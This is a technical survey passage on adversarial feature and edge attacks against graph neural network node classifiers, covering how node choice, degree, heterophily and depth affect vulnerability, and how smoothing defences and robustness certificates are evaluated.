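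How quickly a node's influence spreads also depends on where the node lies. Xu and colleagues point out that a random walk in a densely connected core spreads over nearly all of it in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the core's size, while a walk in the tree-like outskirts of a network stays local for much longer. In their example from the social network Google Plus, a walk from the outskirts covered only a small part of the graph until it reached the core after five steps, then spread suddenly. An extra layer can therefore extend an attacker's range a little or a great deal. But a change that spreads evenly over a core of 1,000 nodes moves each node by only a thousandth of the original change, so wide reach helps only an attacker who can make large changes.

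### One vector added to 1% of the nodes

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, used column sums to choose which nodes to alter. Their attacker knows the graph but not the network's weights or predictions. The attacker may alter 1% of the nodes, excluding the 10% (30% in another version) with the most links, which represent celebrity accounts that are hard to hijack. The attacker adds the same vector ε to the features of every altered node, so the only choice is which nodes to alter.

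A small change at node i moves the scores of every node j by an amount proportional to Mᴸ(j, i), and the loss changes according to how sensitive it is to those scores. Ma, Ding and Mei assume that labels and the network's typical mistakes follow the same distribution everywhere in the graph. The expected sensitivity is then the same for every j, and the expected change in the loss is, to first order,

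C × Σⱼ Mᴸ(j, i)

where C does not depend on i. The attacker doesn't need to know C to rank the nodes, because the column sums come from the graph alone. Ma, Ding and Mei call this strategy RWCS, for random walk column sum.

When a GCN was attacked this way on CiteSeer, the loss rose almost in proportion to ε, but accuracy soon stopped falling. The loss on a node can keep growing after its prediction is already wrong, without lowering accuracy any further. Nodes with high column sums may also reach many of the same targets, so altering all of them wastes part of the budget.

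The loss used in the derivation is another problem. For each node, it is the highest class score minus the score of the correct class, so it is zero when the network classifies the node correctly, and a small enough change leaves it at zero. The formula therefore measures only how much worse the attack makes predictions that are already wrong.

Their greedy correction, GC-RWCS, counts targets instead:

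1. For each target, mark the 30 nodes with the most influence on it, using L = 4.
2. Pick the permitted node that has marks from the most targets.
3. Remove those targets from the count, on the assumption that the network now misclassifies them.
4. Exclude the picked node's neighbours from later picks, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The attacker does not need to know the network's depth. Varying L from 3 to 7 typically changed the resulting accuracy by less than two points.

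Ma, Ding and Mei attacked a two-layer GCN and a seven-layer version of Xu and colleagues' JK-Net. JK-Net keeps every layer's output and combines these outputs at the end, so each node can use information from both near and distant neighbours. The table gives accuracies for the JK-Net that joins the layers' outputs end to end, when the attack could not change the 10% of nodes with the highest degree.

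| Graph | Network | No attack | Random nodes | Highest permitted degree | Column sum | Greedy correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | GCN | 85.6% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Cora | JK-Net | 86.2% | 68.8% | 60.7% | 71.2% | 52.7% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 75.1% | 71.3% | 67.5% | 69.9% | 65.1% |
| CiteSeer | JK-Net | 72.9% | 60.8% | 52.5% | 60.8% | 46.6% |
| PubMed | GCN | 85.7% | 82.0% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 77.3% |
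| PubMed | JK-Net | 85.8% | 75.9% | 63.4% | 70.7% | 62.1% |

On Cora, 1% of the graph is 27 papers. For each altered paper, JK-Net made about 33 fewer correct predictions and the GCN about 7 fewer, so nearly all the new errors were at papers whose words had not changed. Against JK-Net on Cora and CiteSeer, the plain column-sum attack did no better than picking nodes at random, while the greedy correction did much better. Against the GCN on Cora, however, the greedy correction did no better than picking the permitted nodes with the most links.

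The change to each node was fairly large. On Cora, ε adds or subtracts 1 in 28 of the 1,433 entries, so its length is 5.3, compared with 4.4 for the whole row of a 19-word paper. The attack also adds ε regardless of the existing values, so an entry can become −1 or 2, although valid entries are only 0 or 1.

The attack also used some information about the network. To build ε, Ma, Ding and Mei averaged the gradient of the loss over all nodes, took the 2% of features with the largest averages and used their signs. They argue that an attacker could get such coarse information from knowledge of the subject. To test this, they generated two artificial graphs and told the attacker a couple of important features, but nothing about the trained network. The greedy attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0% on the first graph and from 85.2% to 77.5% on the second. On the second graph, choosing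 the permitted nodes with the most links lowered accuracy equally well.

### Depth or architecture

JK-Net may have lost so much more accuracy than the GCN because it had seven layers instead of two, or because its architecture is different. Later experiments help to separate these explanations. The table shows how many points of accuracy the JK-Net that keeps the largest value across layers lost on Cora in three papers, under the same greedy correction.

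| Experiment | GCN | GAT | JK-Net | Layers in JK-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) | 7.1 | 29.7 | 32.5 | 7 |
| Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) | 15.5 | 30.2 | 28.3 | 7 |
| Yang and colleagues (2024) | 3.2 | 30.6 | 8.0 | 2 |

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, gave all three networks two layers, and JK-Net lost only 8.0 points, so depth probably explains most of its earlier losses. How JK-Net combines its layers seems to matter less, since in the 2020 experiment the version that joins them ended at 52.7% and the version that takes their maximum ended at 53.3%.

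GAT lost about 30 points in every experiment, though it had only two layers in the 2021 and 2024 papers, so depth can't explain its results. GAT computes its averaging weights from the features, so altering a node's features may also increase that node's weight. None of the three papers tested this explanation.

The two papers are only loosely comparable because they added different vectors. In 2020, ε came from the gradients of the networks under attack. In 2021, it came from 20 separately trained GCNs and was ten times as strong. A vector built on GCNs probably works better against a GCN than against a JK-Net, which may be one reason the gap between the two narrowed. A cleaner test would apply the same change to GCNs and JK-Nets of matching depth, at several depths.

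### Node choice as influence maximisation

The greedy correction was a heuristic. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, started from the number of errors instead of the loss. Suppose that the attacker adds ε to every node in a set S. Under the same assumption about ReLUs, the network misclassifies node j when

Σ Mᴸ(j, i) over i in S > θⱼ

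The threshold θⱼ is the correct class's score lead over its rival at node j, divided by the shift in scores towards the rival that ε would cause at full strength. A confident prediction has a high threshold, and a stronger ε lowers all the thresholds.

This has the same form as the linear threshold model of social networks, in which people adopt a behaviour once enough of their contacts have. Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing the first adopters so that as many people as possible follow. Ma, Deng and Mei proved that the attacker's version is NP-hard even if the attacker knows every threshold, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases.

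Since the attacker does not know the thresholds, they treat them as random. If each is uniformly distributed up to a maximum a, the expected number of errors grows with

Σⱼ min( Σ Mᴸ(j, i) over i in S, a )

The cap a prevents the attacker from counting the same target twice. Without it, the formula is the column sum again. Each added node contributes less as S grows, a property called submodularity. Picking the best node at each step therefore comes within a guaranteed factor of the best possible set. A second version of the attack, which uses a normal distribution, has the same property.

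Ma, Deng and Mei set the threshold a to 0.01, so a target counts as successfully attacked once altered nodes contribute 1% of its average. The hub and the leaves of the star are then equally good nodes to attack, because a change at any of the six nodes reaches all the others with a weight above 1%, so each scores 6 × 0.01. Protecting the best-connected accounts is therefore a weak defence if attackers can make very large changes elsewhere.

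When the attack could not use the top 10% of nodes, the uniform version lowered accuracy on Cora from 85.5% to 68.8% for a GCN, from 87.7% to 55.9% for GAT and from 85.9% to 56.5% for a seven-layer JK-Net. These accuracies were only one or two points lower than with the greedy correction. Across all graphs, networks and degree limits, both new versions beat every earlier strategy in 15 of 18 comparisons. On a small artificial graph with four communities, the better strategies chose nodes that were spread more evenly across the communities.

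Much of the damage came from the vector rather than the choice of nodes. Adding the same ε to randomly chosen nodes lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 8 points, and that of GAT and JK-Net by about 16 each. The vector changed 28 entries by 10 each, so its length was about 53, twelve times that of the feature row of a paper with 19 words. These experiments show how far an extreme change can spread, but they provide little evidence about edits that a reader would not notice.

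### A separate change for each node

Yang and colleagues' attack, GAIM, chooses the nodes and their changes together. It first trains a linear GCN (SGC) as a substitute. For a candidate node i and a nearby target j, it scores each feature as Nettack does, by multiplying influence by weight difference. It then moves the highest-scoring features to their highest or lowest permitted values and checks whether the substitute's prediction for j changes.

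The attack scores node i by the number of predictions it can flip to one common class. It then merges the most frequent changes into a single change for i, and does not count a target again when scoring later nodes. Yang and colleagues require a common class because features that favour different wrong classes can cancel out.

They observed that the best changes for different targets had much in common. The product explains this, because i's influence on j scales the effect of every feature equally and so doesn't change their ranking. For a given pair of classes, the same features are therefore best for every target. Homophily helps the attacker, since neighbours often share a class and are then vulnerable to the same change.

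Yang and colleagues altered 1% of the nodes and 2% of each node's features, again excluding the 10% of nodes with the highest degree. The table gives the accuracies of two-layer networks under their attack and under the uniform version of Ma, Deng and Mei's attack.

| Graph | Network | No attack | 2021 attack, uniform version | GAIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | GCN | 86.3% | 83.5% | 67.6% |
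| Cora | JK-Net | 88.0% | 79.9% | 64.6% |
| Cora | GAT | 85.0% | 52.7% | 61.2% |
| PubMed | GCN | 85.0% | 81.8% | 61.1% |
| PubMed | JK-Net | 86.1% | 83.9% | 52.4% |
| PubMed | GAT | 85.1% | 78.5% | 47.8% |

The older attack harmed the GCN far less here than in its own paper (83.5% accuracy on Cora against 68.8%), so the results depend heavily on the strength of the vector and on other details. When Yang and colleagues gave every node the same change instead of its own, the GCN's accuracy on Cora under their attack was 77.7% instead of 67.4%, so tailoring the changes accounts for about ten points. Their changes also keep features within their allowed values, so an altered entry on Cora is still 0 or 1. But they change 28 words per paper, and a typical paper has only 19.

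Yang and colleagues altered 0.1% of the nodes in Reddit, a graph of 232,965 nodes, and 5% of the features of each. A GCN's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 73.1%, which is about 200 lost predictions for every altered node, although the network has only two layers. The features are continuous and have no natural limits, so the attack could set them to the smallest or largest value in the data. They attribute the large effect to this wide range. GAT did worst. Its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 44.5% even when the altered nodes were chosen at random, and to 16.4% under GAIM.

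### A single altered node

*Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who controls one node and changes its features after training to make the network misclassify one other node. The attack follows the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the attacking node's features, so it needs the network itself or a good imitation. On graphs with 0/1 features, the attack flips the entry with the largest gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. The budget keeps the number of flips below the average number of words in a node.

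In a network with L layers, an altered node can affect a target only if it is at most L links away. The table gives test accuracies for different positions of the altered node.

| Altered node | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Random node at least two links away | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| Random node within reach | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
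| Two random nodes within reach | 67.8% | 42.2% | 69.9% | 84.8% |
| Node with the largest gradient | 64.4% | 37.5% | 68.5% | 53.9% |
| Neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| The target itself | 53.4% | 23.4% | 46.3% | 80.1% |

Editing a random node within reach of the target overturned 11% of the correct predictions on Cora and 30% on CiteSeer. Editing a node at least two links away overturned 5% and 11%, editing the neighbour with the fewest links overturned 24% and 50%, and editing the target itself overturned 34% and 66%. Edits farther from the target did less damage, as the shares of 0.2, 0.08 and 0.04 in the earlier example would suggest, but they still overturned some predictions.

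Finkelshtein and colleagues claim in their abstract that an attacker can force a network to give any target node a chosen label by slightly changing an arbitrary other node. Their table does not support so strong a claim. Every version of the attack failed on most Cora predictions, even though the attacker only had to cause any wrong label. They also write that an attacker who can choose which node to change reduces accuracy by 35 points, but that is true only for Twitter. The average over the four graphs is 23 points.

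To affect as many nodes as possible, an attacker needs to alter a node that many others average over, and the nodes with the highest column sums tend to have many links. When the attack is on one particular target, the best neighbour to alter is one with few links, because it keeps more of its own change between rounds and Â gives it a larger weight in the target's average. Choosing the neighbour this way requires only the graph, and on three of the four graphs it did more damage than choosing the node by gradient.

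Twitter is an exception to the effect of distance, because altering a well-chosen other account did much more harm than altering the target. Results for the chosen accounts varied by about ten points between runs, too little to explain the gap of more than 24 points.

Attackers who control no existing node can add one, and *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a single new node with one link caused graph neural networks to misclassify 95% to 100% of the targets on three graphs.

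## When neighbours are few, different or false

Averaging can repair an altered feature only if the node's neighbours supply enough correct information. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the filter can succeed when a node has few links, its neighbours belong to other classes, the network averages too many times, or some links are false.

### Nodes with few links

The first round of averaging spreads a node's change to its neighbours, and the second brings part of it back. The share that remains on node i after two rounds is

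Â²(i, i) = the mean of 1/(dⱼ + 1) over node i and its neighbours j

because Â²(i, i) adds up the squared weights 1/((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)) over the node and its neighbours.

| Links of the altered node | Links of each neighbour | Share left after two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.50 |

A node with one link keeps more than a quarter of the change, however well connected its neighbour is. In the last row, a hub's 99 neighbours have no other links, so they return half of the change to it. But the hub's score in a linear GCN also depends on all those neighbours' words, so its own words account for only 12% of the total weight, compared with 33% for each neighbour's own words in that neighbour's score.

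Suppose an attacker has to flip ten equally strong words to make an MLP misclassify a paper, and the paper's neighbours belong just as clearly to its class. The attacker then needs 20 flips to mislead a linear GCN with two rounds of message passing if the paper and its only neighbour link only to each other, 50 if every paper has four links, and 110 if every paper has ten.

Most measurements of robustness by degree come from edge attacks, but *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) studies only feature changes. For each node, it computes how many feature entries an attacker can flip before the method can no longer prove that the prediction stays the same. The attacker may edit the target and everything within two links of it, up to 1% of the entries at each node. Under these limits, nodes with a medium number of links were the most robust. The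 paper's explanation is that a node with few neighbours depends heavily on each of them, while a node with many neighbours gives the attacker more places to make changes. The second disadvantage disappears if the attacker can edit only the target.

For edge attacks, the effect of degree depends on the budget. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 450,000 experiments with budgets of one to five changes. Their targets included the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. On the three citation graphs, the attacks made undefended networks misclassify only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets, and nodes with few links were much more vulnerable. Ngo and colleagues argue that attacks have looked stronger than they are because targets are usually chosen without regard to degree.

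Zügner and colleagues instead gave Nettack a budget of the target's degree plus two. The table shows the share of targets that the network still classified correctly.

| Links of the target | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | 100 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 87.8% | 82.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nettack | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

With this budget, well-connected nodes lose nearly all their advantage. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* likewise found no clear bias towards nodes with few edges. When the attacker could change as many edges as the target had, attacks succeeded equally often on targets with one edge and targets with five. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) measured the smallest number of edge changes that misleads a GCN. That number rose with a node's degree, but for many nodes it was less than half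 their degree.

A fixed budget is the more natural assumption for a direct feature attack, because a paper doesn't gain words when it gains citations. The dilution in the first table should therefore help well-connected nodes. However, *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that most nodes in Cora and CiteSeer have few links, that GNNs classify these nodes less accurately, and that the gap is similar or worse in networks with a defence.

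### Neighbours from other classes

Suppose two classes have typical values of 1 and −1, and a node of the first class has four neighbours. The table below shows the results of one round of equal averaging. The last column shows how far an attacker must shift the node's own value to bring the average to zero, the midpoint between the classes. In an MLP, the required shift is always 1.

| Neighbours of the same class | Average | Shift needed |
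| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.6 | 3 |

Averaging gives no protection when two of the four neighbours share the node's class. When fewer do, the average moves to the other class's side. If that happens to every node, training can reverse the sign, and a strongly heterophilic graph can protect its nodes as well as a moderately homophilic one. The attacker would then have to make the node look more typical of its own class. But if some nodes have three neighbours of their own class and others have one, no single rule fits both groups, which is worse for the classifier than consistent heterophily.

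The certification study supports the top half of the table for feature attacks. It measured neighbourhood purity, the share of nodes within two links of a node that the network assigns to the same class as that node. On Cora-ML, almost all nodes that could provably withstand 50 or more flips had a purity of at least 80%.

Evidence from heterophilic graphs again comes mainly from edge attacks. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) reports that small edge changes can severely damage leading GNNs, especially on heterophilic graphs. Ngo and colleagues also found more damage on heterophilic graphs when one edge was changed, but not with larger budgets. Averaged over seven attacks and four undefended networks, one changed edge caused errors at 34% of targets on the heterophilic graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, and at 28% on the citation graphs. Five changes caused errors at 47% of targets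 on the heterophilic graphs and 52% on the citation graphs.

Defences that rely on neighbours being similar work poorly on heterophilic graphs. Many of them delete or weaken links between nodes with different features. According to *Towards Robust Graph Structural Learning Beyond Homophily via Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (2024), this fails because many genuine links in these graphs also join dissimilar nodes, so the feature similarities of genuine and malicious links overlap too much to separate them.

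To measure the harm, Deng and colleagues used several defences to protect GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give each number of averaging rounds, and changed edges with Nettack.

| Defence | Chameleon, clean | Chameleon, attacked | Squirrel, clean | Squirrel, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.5% | 66.3% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| TSVD | 62.1% | 60.4% | 33.0% | 31.2% |
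| Pro-GNN | 58.8% | 57.1% | 31.8% | 27.3% |
| GNNGuard | 64.9% | 62.2% | 34.2% | 33.4% |
| GARNET | 72.9% | 71.8% | 44.9% | 43.6% |

Three of the four defences did more harm than the attack. The exception was GARNET, Deng and colleagues' own method, which rebuilds the links from the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix and does not assume that neighbours are similar.

GNNGuard, which prunes links between dissimilar nodes, also shows how a low error rate can mislead. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, it deleted every link in Chameleon, so attacks that changed edges caused no misclassifications. With no links left, it offered no more protection against feature attacks than an MLP.

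### Keeping a node's own features separate

Some networks for heterophilic graphs keep a node's own features separate from the average over its neighbours. GraphSAGE, for example, places a node's own features beside the mean of its neighbours' features and trains separate weights for the two. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, argued that this also helps against edge attacks, because false links cannot corrupt the part that holds the node's own features.

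A linear graph network can average a node with its neighbours in equal shares, or it can give the node a chosen weight α and divide the rest among its neighbours. On homophilic graphs with a regular structure, a single harmful edge change provably does strictly less damage to the second kind of network if α is greater than the node's equal share, 1/(d + 1), where d is its number of neighbours.

They then attacked two-layer networks with Nettack before training, allowing as many edge changes as the target node had edges. FB100 has two classes and a homophily of 0.53, so its edges are almost random with respect to class. Snap has five classes and a homophily of 0.13.

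| Network | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | FB100, clean | FB100, attacked | Snap, clean | Snap, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 82.8% | 18.3% | 56.1% | 0.0% | 30.6% | 2.2% |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2% | 21.7% | 56.7% | 2.8% | 27.8% | 4.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2% | 36.7% | 60.0% | 33.9% | 24.4% | 16.7% |
| H2GCN | 82.8% | 38.9% | 60.6% | 27.8% | 30.0% | 12.8% |
| CPGNN | 81.7% | 47.2% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 28.9% | 21.7% |
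| APPNP | 72.2% | 58.3% | 58.9% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 25.0% |

All the networks except the GCN treat a node's own features separately in some way. They all did better than the GCN under attack, but GPR-GNN (the GPRGNN of the previous test) did so only slightly, so the design alone does not guarantee much. On CiteSeer and Snap, an MLP beat every GNN under attack. These accuracies come from only 60 targets in each of three runs, but Ngo and colleagues also found GraphSAGE the most resistant of their four undefended networks on the citation graphs. Its average error rate was 48% when Nettack was applied before training, against 53% to 57% for the others.

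Neither result carries over to feature attacks. In the second network of Zhu and colleagues, if every node has d links and the graph has no short loops, the share of a direct feature change that stays on the target after two rounds is

α² + (1 − α)²/d

This expression is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1), the ordinary average. Any larger α strengthens the network against false links and weakens it against changes to the target's own features. The table shows the effect for d = 4.

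| Own weight α | Change at the target | Change at one neighbour | Change two links away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 (ordinary average) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.0025 |

Separate treatment weakens changes from distant nodes, but at α = 0.5 a change at a direct neighbour reaches the target more strongly than it would without separate treatment. GraphSAGE could in principle learn weights that ignore a node's own features, but this is unlikely on a heterophilic graph, because those features may be the best information available. Zhu and colleagues left all features unchanged, so their experiments do not measure this exposure. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with noisy nodes, residual connections made networks more fragile, which suggests that the exposure is real.

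### Too many rounds

A low-frequency pattern also shrinks if a network averages over neighbours enough times. Cora's class patterns, with an average frequency of about 0.18, would keep only 14% of their size after ten rounds. The sum of squared differences across edges, called the Dirichlet energy in research on oversmoothing, shrinks with the square of this factor and would fall to 2%.

Smoothing shrinks class patterns more slowly than most changes to a single node, so some extra depth helps to hide an alteration. The next table compares the two on a large graph where every node has four links and there are no short loops. It treats the whole class pattern as lying at frequency 0.18. The second-to-last column divides what remains of the class pattern by what remains of the change at the altered node. The last column divides it by the typical size of the remaining noise when every node starts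 with independent random noise.

| Rounds | Class pattern left | One-node change left at that node | Pattern ÷ change | Pattern ÷ noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.085 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.046 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.027 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.011 | 8.1 | 2.5 |

The second round does not reduce the altered node's share, because the neighbours return as much as the node loses. The class pattern stands out best from random noise, and so is easiest to classify, after six or seven rounds, but it stands out best from a one-node change after about 13. A defender who cares only about altered nodes would therefore choose roughly twice the depth that suits ordinary classification, and would lose accuracy on the other nodes.

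These exact depths do not apply to Cora. Its neighbourhoods overlap, its class patterns contain many frequencies, and Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers. Extra rounds also let an attacker affect a node indirectly by altering nodes further away.

In *Deep Graph Neural Networks via Posteriori-Sampling-based Node-Adaptive Residual Module*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) grouped the nodes of the three citation graphs by degree and found that oversmoothing made the representations of nodes with many links more alike than those of nodes with few. They attribute this to overlapping neighbourhoods, since two hubs average over many of the same nodes. Well-connected nodes, which gain most from averaging under a direct feature attack, are therefore also the first to be oversmoothed. Zhou and colleagues also note that networks need more depth when some nodes' features are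 missing. An altered node is in a similar position, because it needs information from others to replace its own.

One remedy is a residual connection whose strength varies by node. Shirzadi, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Adaptive Initial Residual Connections for GNNs with Theoretical Guarantees*, proved that such a connection keeps the Dirichlet energy above a positive limit at any depth. Without trained weights and nonlinearities, repeated averaging with starting features H⁽⁰⁾ approaches

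(I − ΛS)⁻¹(I − Λ)H⁽⁰⁾

where S is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops and the diagonal matrix Λ holds each node's weight on its neighbours, between 0 and 1. The matrix in front of H⁽⁰⁾ is invertible, so two different sets of features never end up with the same representations. This is what prevents oversmoothing, but it also means that no feature change can disappear completely, including an attacker's.

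In the main version of Shirzadi and colleagues' method, the network computes each node's weight from the node's own features, so an attacker who edits the features can also change how much the network relies on them. A simpler version sets the weights by PageRank, which depends only on the links, so a feature attack cannot change them. This version performs about as well.

### False links

If some links are false, the network averages features from unrelated nodes into the target's. Suppose that a paper and its four neighbours all have the value 1, and that a typical paper of another class has −1. Replacing all 19 of the paper's words with words of the other class takes 38 flips and lowers the equally weighted average of the five papers from 1 to 0.6. Adding one false link to a paper of the other class instead lowers the average nearly as much, to 0.67. Without smoothing, the false link would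 have no effect, while rewriting the paper would be enough for the attack to succeed.

An attacker can also combine false links with feature changes. In this example, it takes five false links to bring the average to zero, but only three if the attacker also fully rewrites the node's own features.

Zügner and colleagues found that, on Nettack's substitute model, changing edges alone did more than changing features alone, but changing both was most effective and caused a misclassification after about three changes on average. Nettack picks the best available change at each step, so the gain from combining them means that feature flips were sometimes the better choice.

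Added edges can damage accuracy even when they are not carefully chosen. As a baseline, Zügner and colleagues linked each target to randomly selected nodes of other classes, with the same budget as Nettack. A GCN's accuracy on the targets fell from 90% to 61% on Cora-ML, from 88% to 60% on CiteSeer, and from 93% to 36% on PolBlogs, a graph of political blogs.

Better attacks choose which nodes to connect. Zhu and colleagues examined Nettack's successful single-edge changes and found that nearly all were additions. On the citation graphs, each added edge joined the target to a node of another class. On the heterophilic graphs, each joined it to a node that the substitute network *predicted* to be in another class, whatever its true class. Almost all the nodes joined to the targets had only one or two links, because Â gives more weight to neighbours with few links. If a paper with four links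 gains a fifth, the new neighbour gets a weight of 0.24 if it had one link before, but only 0.09 if it had 20.

On a heterophilic graph, even a link between two nodes of the same class can be harmful. Zhu and colleagues proved this for a simplified network when both nodes have many links. With five classes, a target with 10 links and a partner with 20, such a link is harmful if homophily is below about 0.08. In practice, Nettack tended to choose partners with few links, so this case rarely arose.

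Removing links between dissimilar nodes works well on homophilic graphs. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, when Nettack changed one edge after training, a GCN misclassified 30% of the Cora targets and GNNGuard misclassified 7%. These attacks were not designed against GNNGuard.

This kind of defence judges links by the nodes' features, so it needs those features to be correct, and removing links cannot restore them. *Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020) tested GCN-Jaccard, which also drops links between dissimilar nodes, after adding Gaussian noise to every node's features. At the lowest of three noise levels, GCN-Jaccard scored 61.1% and an ordinary GCN scored 64.0%. At the highest, both scored about 31%.

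An attacker who can change both features and edges could first edit a node he controls until its words resemble the target's, and then link the two. The defence would keep the link, and averaging would carry later changes in that node's features to the target, as long as the two nodes stayed similar enough. This attack follows from how these defences work, but none of these experiments tested it.

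## How the robustness of a smoothing defence is measured

A network's robust accuracy is the share of nodes that it still classifies correctly after the most harmful change within the attacker's budget. Nobody can compute this number for a realistic GCN, because there are too many possible changes to check. An attack gives an upper limit on it. PGD at a budget of 10 left a GCN on Cora with 59.6% accuracy, so its robust accuracy at that budget is at most 59.6%, and a better attack might lower this limit. A proof gives a lower limit by identifying correctly classified nodes whose predictions no permitted change can alter.

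Research on smoothing defences uses four measures:

| Measure | What researchers do | What a good score can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under a transferred attack | Compute changes on another network, often a linear GCN, and apply them to the defence | The defence withstands these particular changes |
| Accuracy under an adaptive attack | Compute changes with full knowledge of the defence | A serious attempt to break the defence failed |
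| Expected robustness | Draw random changes within the budget and count how often the output moves too far | The defence withstands random errors |
| Certificate | Prove for each node that no permitted change alters its prediction | Robust accuracy is at least this high |

### What the filter adds to a bound

SepAttack's smooth change moves the class scores of a linear GCN by δσ₁, where δ is the length of the change and σ₁ is the largest singular value of the weights W. No change of the same length can move them further. The filter doesn't alter this bound, however many rounds of averaging it applies. For a GCN with ReLUs, the bound uses the product of the layers' largest singular values instead of σ₁.

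For edge attacks, *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) shows that the change in a filter's output is at most a constant C times the size of the change in the graph matrix. C equals K for K rounds of averaging and c for the gain 1/(1 + cλ). More smoothing therefore loosens the guarantee against edge attacks, while the guarantee against feature attacks stays the same.

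To turn a bound into a statement about predictions, we need the node's margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score. If the scores move by a vector of length s, the margin falls by at most √2 × s. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general theorem for a network with Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which the network can enlarge a change to its input. With ℓ2 norms, no change shorter than

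margin / (√2 × K)

can alter the prediction. This length is the certified radius.

The filter can improve the radius for one target node, depending on the limit on the attacker. Suppose every node has four links, the graph has no short loops, and an MLP and a linear GCN with two rounds of averaging have the same W.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest shift of the target's scores, MLP | Largest shift, linear GCN |
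| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole change has length δ | δσ₁ | 0.29 δσ₁ |
| Each node's change has length ε | εσ₁ | εσ₁ |

The 0.29 is the Euclidean norm of the target's row in Â². With a total budget, perturbing one node leaves less for the others, while with a budget per node the attacker can push the target and the 16 nodes around it in the same direction, each by the full amount.

Averaging also shrinks the margin. If the class pattern lies at frequency 0.18, two rounds of averaging leave 67% of it. The GCN's certified radius is then 2.3 times the MLP's with a total budget, but 0.67 times the MLP's with a budget per node. Whether smoothing looks helpful therefore depends on the type of budget, and a paper that reports a single radius may have chosen one without discussing it.

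### GCORN and expected robustness

Since the filter does not tighten the bound over the whole graph, another approach is to control the weights. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* with GCORN, a GCN whose weight matrices stay close to orthonormal, so their singular values stay close to 1.

GCORN applies a correction to each weight matrix during training. It first divides the matrix by its largest singular value, then repeats the step

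W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

or a version with more terms. The step changes a singular value s to s(1 + ½(1 − s²)), so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A few repetitions are enough, and the cost does not grow with the graph. One can also differentiate through the correction, so the network trains as usual.

Abbahaddou and colleagues motivate this with a theorem about expected robustness. They define a network's vulnerability as the probability that a random change within budget ε moves its output by more than a threshold τ. Their theorem limits this probability for a GCN with L layers. In one version, the limit is

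γ = ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ × … × ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ × ε × ŵ / τ

where ŵ is the largest total weight of the walks of length L − 1 from any one node, using the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops. They conclude that sparser graphs are safer, since a change has fewer walks to follow. But if all nodes have the same number of links, ŵ is exactly 1, whether that number is 2 or 200. Uneven degrees raise it: for walks of length 1 in a star with five leaves, it is √5, or 2.24. It is never below 1 on a graph with links, so averaging does not tighten this bound either.

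The theorem is also closer to a worst-case bound than its name suggests. A product of this form, with walks as long as the number of averaging rounds, limits the shift for every permitted change. If the product is below τ, no permitted change can cause a shift above the threshold, so the true probability is zero. If it is above τ, then γ, which is the product divided by τ, is above 1 and gives no information, since a probability can't exceed 1.

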